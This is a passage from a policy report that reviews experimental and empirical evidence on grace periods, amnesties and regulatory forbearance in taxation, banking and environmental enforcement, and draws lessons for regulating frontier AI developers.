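Only the prison warning clearly raised the amount paid, by about 25 percent. Across the whole sample, the "last chance" warning persuaded hardly more debtors to join than the plain reminder did, but it worked much better on employers with 17 or more workers. About 45 percent of these employers joined without any message, and the "last chance" and prison warnings each raised that share by roughly 5 percentage points.

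The large employers' response is surprising because the country had already held amnesties in 2001, 2007 and 2012, and it postponed the 2020 amnesty's deadline from January 1 to December 1, 2021. The response also seems to contradict the five-year example, in which a developer is more likely to join if it thinks the leniency will last. But debtors who expect another amnesty can wait for it, so a firm closing date for joining brings them in, whereas the developer in the five-year example was put off by a firm date for enforcement. A regulator can therefore be strict about the date for signing without losing recruits.

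Gil and colleagues also compared income tax payments before and after the amnesty and found no sign that the messages reduced these payments, but the estimates are too imprecise to be reassuring. For the prison warning, the 95 percent confidence interval includes a fall of about $570 a year, nearly a quarter of what the average debtor had been paying. The sample contained only people who owed tax, so the study couldn't show whether the amnesty discouraged those who had always paid.

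*Do Tax Amnesties Really Work?*, a 2020 summary from the Inter-American Development Bank, covers two trials by Castro and Scartascini with more than 54,000 people who owed property tax in Santa Fe, Argentina. The city sent some of them its usual notice about an amnesty and others a clearer one. The clearer notice raised participation by 30 percent among people with old debts and by 7 percent among people with newer ones. The old debts were close to the five-year limit after which they would lapse unless the city went to court, so those debtors may have had more reason to expect legal action. But the notices also made recipients' neighbours who had previously paid on time less likely to pay.

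The equivalent in a code of practice would be a company that was ready to comply on time and then saw its rivals get another year. The harm may be smaller if the grace period is announced before the rule applies, because nobody will feel foolish for having obeyed it. An extension announced just before the deadline is closer to the Santa Fe case.

In both countries the amnesty was open to every eligible debtor, and the researchers randomised only the messages. The results therefore measure the effect of persuading more people to accept leniency, not the effect of offering an amnesty at all.

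Amnesty experiments also provide little evidence about the fear of disclosure, which may matter more to AI developers than to householders. Economists have argued that the heaviest tax evaders are less likely to join an amnesty, partly because the government could use what it learns about them. Torgler and Schaltegger note that Italy's 1982 amnesty dealt with this by stopping the tax authority from learning how much income people had hidden. A regulator can't copy that solution if it wants to learn about the firms it is recruiting.

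### Starting small and raising the stakes

Besides leniency, a regulator can ask for little at first and more later. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *One Step at a Time*, tested whether this helps groups cooperate. They recruited 256 people, mostly students, at a university in Beijing and put them in groups of four. In each round every member received 20 points and chose whether to contribute a fixed stake. If all four contributed, each got back twice the stake. If anyone didn't contribute, those who did lost their stake. Members couldn't talk, and after each round they learned only whether everyone had contributed.

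The experimenters assigned groups at random to different paths towards the same full stake, which was 14 points in most sessions.

| Stakes in rounds 1 to 6 | Stakes in rounds 7 to 12 | Groups succeeding in round 7 | Groups succeeding in round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 throughout | 14 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 throughout | 14 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Rising from 2 to 12 | 14 | 66.7% | 61.1% |

Each path had 18 groups. By the end, 11 of the gradual groups were still cooperating, compared with 6 of those whose stake jumped and 3 of those that started at 14. The gradual groups' lead over those that started at 14 is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), but their lead over those whose stake jumped is less certain (p = 0.06).

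The first round explains much of the difference. About 60 percent of people contributed when the stake was 14, and more than 90 percent did when it was 2. Since all four members had to contribute, small differences between individuals became large differences between groups. If each member contributes with probability 0.9, all four do so with probability

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66,$$

but at 0.6 the figure is only 0.13. Groups that failed once rarely recovered, because nobody wanted to lose another stake. Success in the gradual groups, by contrast, gave members a reason to trust one another at the next, slightly higher stake.

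The path that jumped from 2 to 14 looks like a grace period, and the rising path looks like a phase-in. Groups whose stake jumped did as well as the gradual groups for six rounds, with about 70 percent succeeding, but then half of the successful ones failed in a single round. This suggests that a year of easy cooperation is poor evidence that firms will cooperate once full requirements apply. It also supports raising requirements in steps during the lenient period. The experiment was harsher than most real grace periods, though, because participants learned the stake only at the start of each round and the jump surprised them. A firm under a grace period knows the date and the requirements in advance.

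The game also leaves out the problem that worries regulators most, which is that a player might gain by holding back while the others contribute. Its players only had to trust one another to contribute, and starting small helps with that. In a prisoner's dilemma, as in Barrett's treaties, trust isn't enough. Ye and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Samuelson, in which people played a prisoner's dilemma twice. Starting small was the best arrangement there too, but cooperation was low in the round with high stakes. They also cite an experiment by Offerman and van der Veen, in which a large subsidy for contributing to a public good worked better when it arrived at once than when it grew slowly. So a gradual start seems most useful to developers that would accept a safety rule if they were sure their rivals would follow it, and less useful to those that would gain by breaking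 it.

A second stage of the Beijing experiment tested whether the habit of cooperating survived a change of partners. The experimenters reshuffled everyone into new groups at the full stake. In the first round, 86 percent of people from the gradual groups contributed, compared with 74 percent of the others. But the new groups didn't succeed more often as a result, and the difference disappeared by the next round. This points to a risk in starting with a few committed members and admitting others later, because the early members may stop cooperating if the newcomers don't cooperate.

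### Extra inspections of Indian factories

A lenient period often consists of frequent contact between officials and firms, with little punishment, and responsive regulation starts the same way. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested whether more contact is enough to change what firms do. Working with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, they doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen set of industrial plants and assigned the extra visits at random within that set. They did not change the penalties for pollution.

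The plants that received twice as many inspections complied only slightly more. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting, since the extra inspections were random and used up inspectors' time at plants where there was less to find. When the regulator chose for itself, it concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections the regulator chose cut pollution by an estimated three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though its information about the plants was poor.

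The trial suggests that contact alone has little effect, so a regulator that spends the lenient year of a grace period in regular meetings with every signatory might see only a small change in conduct. It also supports letting officials choose whom to inspect. The trial can't show how the plants would have responded to higher penalties, because it didn't vary them.

### From students and factories to a few very large firms

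None of these experiments randomly assigned a grace period or a cure period to firms. Each tested one part of a grace period, so they don't show how the parts work together.

Fonseca and Myles point out that students are a doubtful stand-in for taxpayers, because they have no experience of paying tax and may respond only to the money at stake. This may matter less for AI developers, since a company whose lawyers calculate the cost of compliance could behave more like these students than a householder would. But the regulator in a laboratory experiment is a computer program or an experimenter with a script. Participants can't lobby it, threaten to move abroad or sit on the committee that writes its standards, so the experiments can't test whether a regulator will keep its deadline when an important firm is unprepared.

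Size can also change the response. In the Dominican study, the largest 1 percent of taxpayers, ranked by number of employees, owed 87 percent of the known debt, a concentration similar to that of frontier AI. The messages had no consistent effect on small taxpayers, so researchers who tested only them would have concluded that the messages didn't work. But the top group began at 17 employees, and most of its members had little in common with an AI company that can hire former regulators.

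A better experiment on frontier developers may be impossible because there are so few of them. Suppose there were six, and a regulator drew lots to give three of them a grace period. Even if those three later complied and the other three didn't, the result could be chance. If three were going to comply whatever the regulator did, the lottery would pick exactly those three one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six. The six would also watch one another, as the neighbours did in Santa Fe, so leniency for three could change what the others did. A lottery is more practical where a regulator deals with thousands of firms, for example to decide which of them receive a cure notice under a privacy law like California's.

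## Banks given relief compared with banks that were not

Bank regulators have relaxed rules for large firms that can lobby, a situation laboratory experiments cannot reproduce. Banks also report their loans in enough detail for researchers to see what followed. The two best-studied cases are India after 2008 and American savings institutions in the 1980s. Both concern *capital*, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. When a borrower stops paying, a bank normally has to count the loan as bad and set money aside against the loss. This reduces its capital, and if capital falls too far, the bank has to raise more.

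### India's emergency relief for bad loans

In August 2008 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, relaxed its rule for *restructured* loans, whose terms a bank eases to help the borrower keep paying. Banks had generally been required to downgrade such a loan and raise the money set aside for it from at most 1 percent of its value to 10 percent. The change let them keep counting the loan as good. The central bank wanted to help sound firms that had run short of cash in the global financial crisis, but Chari, Jain and Kulkarni (2022) point out in *The Unholy Trinity* that it gave banks no explicit test for telling those firms from failing ones.

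The relief seems to have worked at first. *Regulatory Forbearance*, a chapter of the Government of India's economic survey for 2020–21, records that economic growth recovered from 3.1 percent in the financial year 2009 to 8.5 percent within two years. Exports, industrial output and bank lending had also recovered by 2011. The chapter argues that the central bank should have ended the relief then, but the relief ran until April 2015. Restructured loans grew from 0.74 percent of all loans in 2008 to 6.94 percent in 2015, and reached 8.49 percent at state-owned banks.

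That rise could mean that banks were propping up failing firms, or only that more firms needed help. Mannil, Nishesh and Tantri (2020), in *Medicine Or An Addictive Drug?*, used difference-in-differences to separate the two explanations. Every bank had received the relief, so they compared banks that could use it more, because the crisis had hit more of their borrowers, with banks that could use it less. They looked at how the two groups treated the same firm in the same year, so a firm's own troubles couldn't explain a difference. The table gives the extra amount that the more exposed banks restructured, compared with 2002 to 2008, in millions of rupees, with standard errors in brackets.

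| Period | Basic estimate | Allowing for banks' ownership and their chief executives' tenure |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2011 | 9.07 (12.95) | 10.13 (13.68) |
| 2012 to 2015 | 34.58 (16.74) | 35.95 (17.64) |

In the crisis years the estimate is smaller than its standard error, so the data show no clear difference between the two groups. In the later years it is about twice its standard error, just enough to be significant at the 5 percent level. Banks given relief apparently chose borrowers carefully during the emergency and became careless when the relief continued after it. The evidence for a clean break is limited, though, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the crisis years runs from about −16 to 34 million rupees, which almost reaches the later estimate.

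Borrower defaults show the same pattern. Among firms whose loans banks restructured during the relief, the proportion in default rose by 51 percent after restructuring, compared with 6 percent for firms with loans restructured before 2008.

#### Why the relief was hard to end

Many Indian banks became less prepared for the normal rule during their grace period, when they were supposed to be preparing for it, and each year of relief made the rule harder to restore. Mannil and colleagues found that these banks paid out profits inflated by the relief as dividends. This left them short of capital even after the economy had recovered, "forcing the regulator to continue forbearance". By 2015, according to the Government of India, banks that had restructured more loans had capital ratios almost 2.5 percentage points lower than those that had restructured fewer.

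The government also had its own reasons to let the relief continue. It owned banks holding about 70 percent of the industry's assets, so it received some of the dividends and would have had to pay for much of the new capital. Chari and colleagues describe the relief as a way for the state to postpone that payment.

The central bank announced in May 2013 that the relief would end on April 1, 2015, and kept to that date. But other ways of easing troubled loans remained open or appeared. The timeline in an earlier presentation of the same research (Chari, Jain and Kulkarni, 2020) lists a scheme for infrastructure loans in 2014 and two more schemes in 2015 and 2016, before a stricter framework in February 2018. A regulator can therefore end one form of relief on schedule while much of the leniency continues through other schemes.

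#### What came out afterwards

When the relief ended, the central bank inspected the banks' books. Bad loans rose from 4.3 percent of all loans in 2014–15 to 7.5 percent a year later and 11.2 percent in 2017–18. Many of these loans had been bad for years. The inspection also missed some bad loans. Yes Bank, a large private lender, reported that 0.76 percent of its loans were bad in 2016 and 16.8 percent in 2020.

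The central bank had not required banks to raise capital after the inspection. The government planned to put about 700 billion rupees into state-owned banks over four years but ended up putting in 2.5 trillion. Banks that had to admit more losses cut their lending, and they cut it more for healthy firms than for weak ones. Ending the leniency on time would have cost less, but ending it without making sure banks could meet the normal rule did further damage.

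Chari and colleagues studied whether banks' habits changed when the relief ended. They matched about 8,300 firms with their main banks from 2006 to 2016 and compared state-owned with private banks, weak with healthy firms, and the years before the relief with those after it began. They counted a firm as weak if it had substantial debt and paid less interest than a benchmark rate for good borrowers. During the relief, state-owned banks' lending to weak firms grew 26 to 28 percent more than private banks' did, mostly because private banks pulled back, although they could use the same relief.

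The gap did not close significantly after the central bank announced the end of the relief. Banks restructured fewer loans, but their total lending to weak firms did not fall, which suggests that they kept those firms afloat with new loans instead. Healthy firms were more likely than weak ones to move to private banks. Still, the lack of a significant reversal does not prove that the ties lasted, and the data end in March 2016, less than a year after the relief ended.

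A new bankruptcy law in 2016 didn't quickly solve the problem either. Kulkarni, Ritadhi and colleagues found in *Unearthing Zombies* that it had only a limited effect on whether banks admitted that loans were bad, particularly at banks with little capital. In 2018 the central bank set time limits and took away lenders' discretion over which loans to count as bad.

The Government of India recommends that regulators announce in advance the level of economic recovery at which relief will end. This is a version of Kydland and Prescott's policy that depends on observable events. It avoids the weakness of the coal plant exemption because no single bank controls economic growth.

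The same survey also compares countries where bad loans peaked in 2009 or 2010 with those where they peaked between 2015 and 2019. Average growth fell by 0.8 percentage points in the first group and 1.7 in the second. But the survey groups countries by when bad loans peaked, not by how lenient their regulators were, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effects of relief. India is in the second group, but its growth fell by only 0.31 points.

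### America's savings institutions

American savings institutions, known as thrifts, took short-term deposits and lent them out as fixed-rate mortgages lasting decades. When interest rates soared in the early 1980s, they had to pay depositors more than many of their old mortgages earned. Regulators responded by cutting the capital requirement from about 5 percent of assets to 4 percent in 1980 and 3 percent in 1982. They also loosened the accounting rules, for example by letting weak thrifts count promissory notes from their own deposit insurer as capital. President Reagan said "I think we've hit a home run" when he signed the 1982 act that made the policy official (Hundtofte 2017, *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?*). After 1987, regulators largely ignored the capital standards.

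*Capital Forbearance and Thrifts* (DeGennaro and Thomson, 1992) examines whether taxpayers would have paid less if regulators had acted at once. Of the 4,038 thrifts in 1979, 996 fell short of the capital standard, and 952 of these were still separate institutions at the end of 1980. DeGennaro and Thomson estimated what these thrifts' assets were really worth and calculated that dealing with all 952 in 1980 would have cost $8.36 billion. By July 1992, the authorities had closed 361 of them directly, at a cost of $20.34 billion after discounting to 1980. Including closures up to August 1994, the total was over $16 billion more than prompt action would have cost, in 1979 dollars.

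The estimate is cautious in one respect, because it assigns no cost to thrifts that merged into others that later failed. Regulators had bet that interest rates would fall, and the policy lost money even though rates did fall after 1982. But some of the later losses came from new powers Congress had given thrifts to make riskier loans. The thrifts' insurer also had only $6 billion, less than the estimated cost of prompt action, so regulators could not have closed all the insolvent thrifts in 1980 without money from Congress.

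Other estimates vary widely. A 1991 study for the Congressional Budget Office found that closing thrifts as soon as they became insolvent could have saved up to $66 billion in 1990 dollars. It looked only at thrifts that eventually failed, which DeGennaro and Thomson think may have inflated the result. They also cite work by Benston and Carhill that suggested delaying closure had not been costly.

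Hundtofte studied the effect of leniency on whole states. A simple comparison would be misleading because regulators might have been more lenient where the economy was already weak, so he used differences in state charters. Some states let thrifts become savings banks, which were supervised by a better-staffed federal insurer. It had more than 3,500 employees in 1980, while the other insurer had 34. Most of the charter differences dated from the nineteenth century, so the economy of the 1980s did not cause them. States that received more leniency had a property boom in the 1980s and then a larger bust, in which their real output fell by more than 3 percent on average relative to other states. Leniency toward weak banks also led nearby banks to make riskier loans.

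### Why supervisors put off bad news

Kydland and Prescott showed that even a well-meaning regulator may abandon its deadline. The economist Edward Kane offered a less flattering explanation, which DeGennaro and Thomson summarise. Supervisors are supposed to act for taxpayers, but they also answer to politicians and have careers to protect. A supervisor that closes a hundred thrifts makes the losses public during its own term. If it waits, interest rates may recover, and if they don't, a successor will have to announce the losses.

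In *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L*, Kane and Min-Teh Yu wrote that lenient accounting hid the damage to the insurance fund as well as to the thrifts. The fund did not have to record losses it would eventually cover, which protected the reputations of top officials.

This explains why regulators disguised the losses, which time inconsistency does not. A regulator that extended a deadline because it honestly thought that best for the public would have less reason to hide them. Hundtofte also notes that both the United States and Japan recognised most of their banks' losses only after new supervisory structures were in place. The United States also had a new president by then, which fits Kane's idea that officials leave bad news to their successors. But a shortage of money explains much of the same record. DeGennaro and Thomson think the thrift regulators couldn't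 have acted decisively even if it had been in their interest, because neither the president nor Congress was willing to provide enough money.

### Rules that force supervisors to act

Congress responded in 1991 with a law that requires *prompt corrective action*. When a bank's capital falls below set levels, supervisors must restrict its growth and require a plan to restore its capital. A bank whose capital falls below 2 percent of its assets can no longer operate as before. The law limits the discretion that Kane blamed, because supervisors can no longer choose to ignore the problem. *Preventing Strategic Defaults In Response to Deteriorating Bank Health* (Kashyap, Mahapatro and Tantri, 2022) cites research by Aggarwal and Jacques that found the law had raised banks' capital and reduced their credit risk.

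India has tried both weak and strong triggers for intervening in banks. Its first scheme, in 2002, had numerical thresholds but let the central bank decide whether to act on them. In 2017 IDBI Bank exceeded the limit on bad loans by close to 30 percent, and the central bank still did not put it in the scheme. The loan relief had also weakened the thresholds by letting unhealthy banks report healthy figures and so avoid crossing them. A trigger that depends on what firms report won't work if the regulator lets them report less.

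The central bank therefore inspected the banks' books first and brought in a stricter scheme from the financial year 2018. A bank that breached any one of five measures could now face restrictions ranging from limits on dividends to a halt in lending. Acharya (2018) argued for early and structured intervention in *Prompt Corrective Action*, while he was the central bank's deputy governor.

Kashyap and colleagues tested the stricter scheme with a *regression discontinuity*, which compares banks just past a threshold with banks just short of it. These banks are otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference between them is likely to come from the scheme. The study looked at borrowers who stop repaying a weak bank because they expect it to have no new loans for them. Once a bank entered the scheme, late payment on its loans fell by 1.1 times the average rate before the intervention. Borrowers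 seem to have concluded that the bank would survive and was worth staying on good terms with.

The drop appeared only when the central bank stepped in soon after a mild breach. If a bank's condition had already become much worse, entering the scheme made no difference to its borrowers, so a trigger set too late has little effect.

The study measures borrowers' behaviour, which is only indirect evidence that the banks would later obey the rules, but it also found that the banks' health improved and that they made fewer new loans meant to hide old losses. The scheme also reduced lending in the short term, and its effect on borrowers depends on weak courts, which make a future relationship with the bank a main reason to repay. A later version, *Preventing Defaults in Response to Deteriorating Bank Health*, again compared banks around the entry thresholds and reached the same conclusion across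 different methods and definitions of bank health. Bhamidipati, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) still say there is limited causal evidence on which policies curb risky lending.

Even a firm rule leaves some doubt about whether the regulator will enforce it, especially when many firms breach it. More than a quarter of India's banking system was in the scheme at once, and Kashyap and colleagues suggest that borrowers had reason to wonder whether the central bank would add more banks.

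### Basel III, a phase-in for healthy banks

Basel III is the set of international bank rules that supervisors agreed on after the financial crisis. Its main capital requirement rose in published steps, from 3.5 percent of risk-weighted assets in 2013 to 7 percent in January 2019. Most large international banks met the 2019 level several years early. Investors and analysts compared banks by their capital under the final rules, so a bank that took the full transition period looked weak beside its rivals. National supervisors also pushed banks to comply early by running stress tests that required more capital. Early compliance also suggests that the final level was achievable for most of these banks.

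A phase-in of this kind can work even if the regulator doesn't strictly enforce the interim steps, but it needs a final standard that nobody expects to change and a figure that outsiders can compare. The Indian relief had neither, and it hid the figure investors needed to identify the troubled banks.

The last part of Basel III, by contrast, has been delayed repeatedly. Supervisors agreed in December 2017 that it would start in January 2022, then moved the date to 2023 because of the pandemic. The EU applied most of it from January 2025 but twice postponed the rules for banks' trading, the second time to January 2027. Britain also chose to start in January 2027. American regulators proposed their version in July 2023 and had not adopted a final one by the end of 2025. On the dates set in 2025, British banks and the trading desks of EU banks will start five years later than supervisors first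 agreed.

These rules mostly change how banks calculate their risks, so banks gained less standing with investors by adopting them early. The EU justified its postponement partly by the delay in the United States, because its banks compete with American ones. Frontier AI developers also compete across borders, so a regulator that waits for others to move first could keep extending its grace period for the same reason.

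### Whether any of this applies to healthy firms

The Indian banks and American thrifts that received relief were weak firms in a crisis, and they were already regulated, so these cases can't show whether leniency brings reluctant firms into a scheme. An insolvent thrift's owners also had little left to lose, so they could gamble with government-insured deposits. A profitable AI developer that signs a code of practice is not in that position, so the thrifts' losses are a poor guide to the harm a grace period for it would cause.

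Some of the Indian evidence does concern healthy firms, though. *When emergency medicine becomes a staple diet* (Mannil, Nishesh and Tantri, 2024), the published version of the difference-in-differences study, found that healthy banks that benefited from the relief became short of capital, because the weak borrowers whose loans they had restructured did not recover. Using the relief made these banks, which had not been failing when it began, harder to bring back under the normal rule.

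Kane's argument doesn't depend on insolvency either. An official who has praised a voluntary code and its long list of signatories would be embarrassed to announce a year later that several had not complied. The incentive to delay is the same as in banking, although the sums and the danger to the public may be very different. Banking supervisors at least had capital ratios that could trigger action, but those ratios were useful only when someone had checked the books.

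## Polluters offered leniency compared with those that were not

A regulator that oversees thousands of firms can't check all of their records. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has offered lower penalties to firms that check themselves and report any violations they find. Researchers have compared firms that took up this offer with similar firms that didn't, and have made the same kind of comparison for a voluntary programme on toxic chemicals, the exemption of old power plants, and a few months of relief during the Covid-19 pandemic. Most of these polluters were not failing businesses, so they resemble a profitable AI developer more than the thrifts do.

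### Lower penalties for firms that report themselves

EPA's *audit policy* reduces or waives the penalty for a firm that discovers its own breach, reports it within 21 days and, in most cases, corrects it within 60. EPA also gives a loose assurance that it won't refer the case for criminal prosecution. The firm must have found the breach through systematic checks, before a regulator was likely to. It can't use the policy for repeated breaches or for those that did serious harm. The 60 days work like a cure period, except that they begin when the firm discovers the breach, not when it receives a warning letter.

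Fear of the regulator seems to prompt many of the reports. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they received immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both findings fit the five-year example, in which a developer joins because it has less to lose by joining or more to lose by staying out.

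*Corporate self policing and the environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increase use of the policy. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 randomly chosen companies that hadn't used it and that regulators had caught breaking an environmental law. That comparison group may explain the disagreement, because regulators usually have to look at a company to catch it. These companies had therefore probably received more attention than most, which would hide any effect of enforcement on reporting.

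The same study found that large companies used the policy more than small ones, and mostly for failures to file required reports rather than for serious emissions or permit breaches. This is partly because the policy excludes breaches that did serious harm, but it means that a regulator can receive many self-reports without learning much about the worst pollution. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Is EPA's Get Out of Jail Free Program Working?*, the yearly number of companies reporting themselves rose until 2002, dropped in 2003, peaked in 2005 and then fell for two years. In August 2008 EPA announced two initiatives to reverse the decline and attract reports of more harmful breaches.

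#### Whether the firms that reported improved

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. They matched each facility that had disclosed a breach with others in its industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before the disclosure. The matched sample had 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had disclosed. They then used difference-in-differences to compare the two groups from two years before the disclosure to five years after it.

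They measured performance by "one-time releases", escapes of toxic chemicals outside normal operations, such as from a ruptured tank. Larger plants must report these each year to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. The table compares the change in these releases at facilities that disclosed with the change at their matches. A clean record means no violations or enforcement actions in the year of disclosure or the two years before.

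| Outcome | All facilities | Clean record | Recent breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time releases | −20% | −23% | −7% (not significant) |
| Inspections | −17% | −23% | No significant change |

Facilities had averaged 1.7 one-time releases a year, so the overall drop amounts to about one fewer release every three years. The plants with poor records, which a regulator would most like to change, showed no clear improvement. The difference between the two groups' drops in releases is uncertain (p = 0.06).

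Regulators also inspected facilities with clean records less often after they disclosed violations, although the policy did not offer this. EPA's official position was that self-auditing didn't replace inspections, and a former EPA lawyer told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a "red flag". Toffel and Short (2011), the published version of the study, concluded that firms that reported themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance, and had therefore earned the lighter enforcement.

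Matching can't rule out a selection effect. A new manager who had decided to overhaul safety might have disclosed an old breach and had fewer spills, with or without the policy. Plants also report their own releases, so a careless plant could look clean. Releases are still a better measure than violations, because regulators who visit a plant less often will find fewer violations, however the plant behaves.

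#### Why joining has to cost something

Toffel and Short interpret their results using the idea of a *costly signal*. A regulator can learn something about a firm from its decision to join a scheme only if a careless firm would find joining too burdensome. Reporting a breach meets this test better than most gestures because the firm has to run an auditing system and admit that it broke the law. Adopting a code of conduct usually takes little effort, so careless firms do it too. When an agency makes its scheme easier to join to attract members, it also makes membership less informative.

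Toffel and Short suggest admitting only firms with good records, as some American schemes do, or making it more demanding to join. Both would make membership more informative, but they would also keep out reluctant firms. A regulator that needs every frontier developer in its scheme can't screen them this way, so it would have to learn about them by other means after they joined.

### A voluntary programme without leniency

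In 1991 EPA invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The goals of its 33/50 Program were a cut of 33 percent from 1988 levels by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*. EPA offered members no leniency. Innes and Sam (2008) quote its statement that participation was "enforcement neutral", with no special scrutiny for companies that stayed out and no relief for those that joined. The programme is a useful test of what a scheme achieves when the regulator officially treats members and outsiders alike.

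*EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) found that public recognition and the chance to avoid future liabilities and the costs of mandatory rules still gave American chemical firms strong incentives to join. The study modelled which firms would join, to correct for the selection effect, and found that joining reduced toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. Joining also lowered firms' current return on investment, though investors expected higher profits in the long run.

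Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, found less benefit. Her study examined individual plants, accounted for their choice to join, and excluded two of the program's 17 chemicals. Those two damage the ozone layer, and American law was already phasing them out in line with the Montreal Protocol, so companies had to stop releasing them whether or not they joined.

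A hypothetical example shows how much those two chemicals could matter. Suppose a member and a non-member each release 100 tons a year, including 40 tons of the banned chemicals for the member and 10 for the non-member. The ban eliminates these, and each company cuts its other releases by 10 percent. The member's total falls to 54 tons and the non-member's to 81, so the member's reduction is 27 percentage points larger even though the programme had no effect. Difference-in-differences wouldn't correct this error, because the ban cut the member's releases more. Leaving out the banned chemicals does correct it, since both companies then show a cut of 10 percent.

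Results also depend on whether a study records participation by company or by plant. A company can join while only some of its plants take part, so counting all of its plants as members misclassifies the rest. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, found that participants cut releases significantly faster than non-participants, but that the effect shrank when they used firm-level instead of plant-level participation data. Since plant-level data gave the larger effect in their study, Gamper-Rabindran's use of plants is unlikely to explain why she found less of an effect. The banned chemicals and her way of handling selection are more likely explanations.

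The programme's goals made it look more effective than it was because they counted cuts from 1988, three years before it began. A company could therefore meet part of its pledge with reductions it had already made. The government also changed what firms had to report to the Toxics Release Inventory, a complication noted in a National Science Foundation grant for research on such programmes. On the other hand, comparing members with non-members may understate the programme's effect. If companies feared that EPA would respond to a failed programme with binding rules for everyone, non-members had a reason to cut releases too, and the comparison would not show that effect.

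Researchers could debate these points because plants had to report their releases whether or not they joined the programme. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), who also studied the programme plant by plant, chose the mandatory register because earlier research had found strategic bias in the greenhouse gas cuts that companies reported voluntarily. Nobody can compare members with non-members if only members report and they choose what to report.

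Voluntary schemes in general have a poor record. Toffel and Short cite a 2008 review of environmental programmes, which concluded that participants did not improve more than non-participants. By their own reading, most studies found little connection between self-regulation and measurable improvement.

### Power plants that kept their exemption

The Clean Air Act's exemption for existing power plants gave owners a large benefit without requiring them to do anything. In *Struggling for Air*, which *Grandfathering Coal* (2016) summarises, Revesz and Lienke trace the exemption to political compromises. EPA expected it to fade within 15 to 25 years, according to Power Magazine's *The New Permit for Old Power Plants*, but dozens of plants still had it during the Clinton administration. Three decades after the 1977 amendments, Potts (2007) wrote that more than 60 percent of power plants were wholly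 exempt from many of the Act's requirements and that only about a quarter had completely updated their pollution controls.

The exemption lasted because an owner who scrapped an old plant also gave up its exempt status. In a hypothetical case, an old plant produces power for $30 per megawatt-hour and a new one for $25, including construction. Pollution controls would add $8 at the new plant and $10 at the old one.

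| Rule | Old plant | New plant | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pollution rule | $30 | $25 | Replaces the old plant |
| Rule for new plants only | $30 | $33 | Keeps the old plant |
| Rule for both | $40 | $33 | Replaces the old plant |

An owner may keep an old plant only because the law exempts it. If a new plant would be cleaner even without controls, because it burns less coal for the same power, the exemption leads to more pollution than having no rule at all. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) describes this as a possible short-run effect when the exemption distorts owners' decisions enough.

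Bialek and colleagues (2022) estimated that exempt boilers would have emitted a third less each year if the rules for new sources had applied to them. They also found that owners retired these boilers later and used them more. They roughly calculated that the extra sulphur dioxide alone caused up to $65 billion in damage a year. Such comparisons are difficult mainly because age determined which boilers were exempt. The exempt boilers were older and would probably have been dirtier anyway, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers separated the effect of age from that of the exemption.

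#### What happened when EPA began to enforce

For years EPA did little to enforce the rule that modifying a plant ended its exemption, but in 1999 it sued the owners of 46 plants. Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, estimated each plant's likelihood of being sued from its past emissions and investments. A probability one standard deviation higher was associated with a drop in emissions of about 10 percent shortly before the lawsuits. Owners apparently expected the lawsuits and tried to make their plants less likely targets.

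Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, found that tougher enforcement led owners to cut capital spending at vulnerable plants but had no discernible effect on emissions or the plants' other inputs. By spending less, an owner could keep a plant's exemption without cleaning the plant up.

The two studies disagree about emissions, so it isn't clear that the threat of lawsuits reduced pollution much. Both also measure the effect of late enforcement against owners who had relied on the exemption for more than twenty years, so they can't show how those owners would have responded to a fixed date announced in 1977.

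The Bush administration then tried to solve the investment problem by letting owners make more changes without losing the exemption. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, accepted that this would encourage some useful modernisation but argued that it would discourage other useful changes, such as replacing the plant. In their view, exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives, and fairness to existing owners doesn't justify them. Their argument is legal and theoretical, but it fits the record of the previous thirty years.

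### Five months of relief in 2020

On March 26, 2020, EPA announced that it would not enforce routine monitoring and reporting duties against firms that said the Covid-19 pandemic had prevented them from complying. The announcement gave no end date, but EPA later set one of August 31. Almost any firm could claim to be affected and so qualify for the relief.

Persico and Johnson (2021), in *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, compared counties with many plants on the Toxics Release Inventory with counties that had fewer, before and after the announcement. Pollution rose by 11.8 percent in the counties with more plants, relative to the others. Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID* reports that particulate pollution had not risen after March 26 in any of the three previous years, so a seasonal change is an unlikely explanation.

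Persico and Johnson associate the extra pollution with a 53 percent increase in Covid-19 cases and a 10.6 percent increase in deaths. These figures are less certain than the one for pollution, because another version of the study, described in Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*, gave 39 percent for cases and 19 percent for deaths. Andrew Wheeler, who then ran EPA, rejected the findings.

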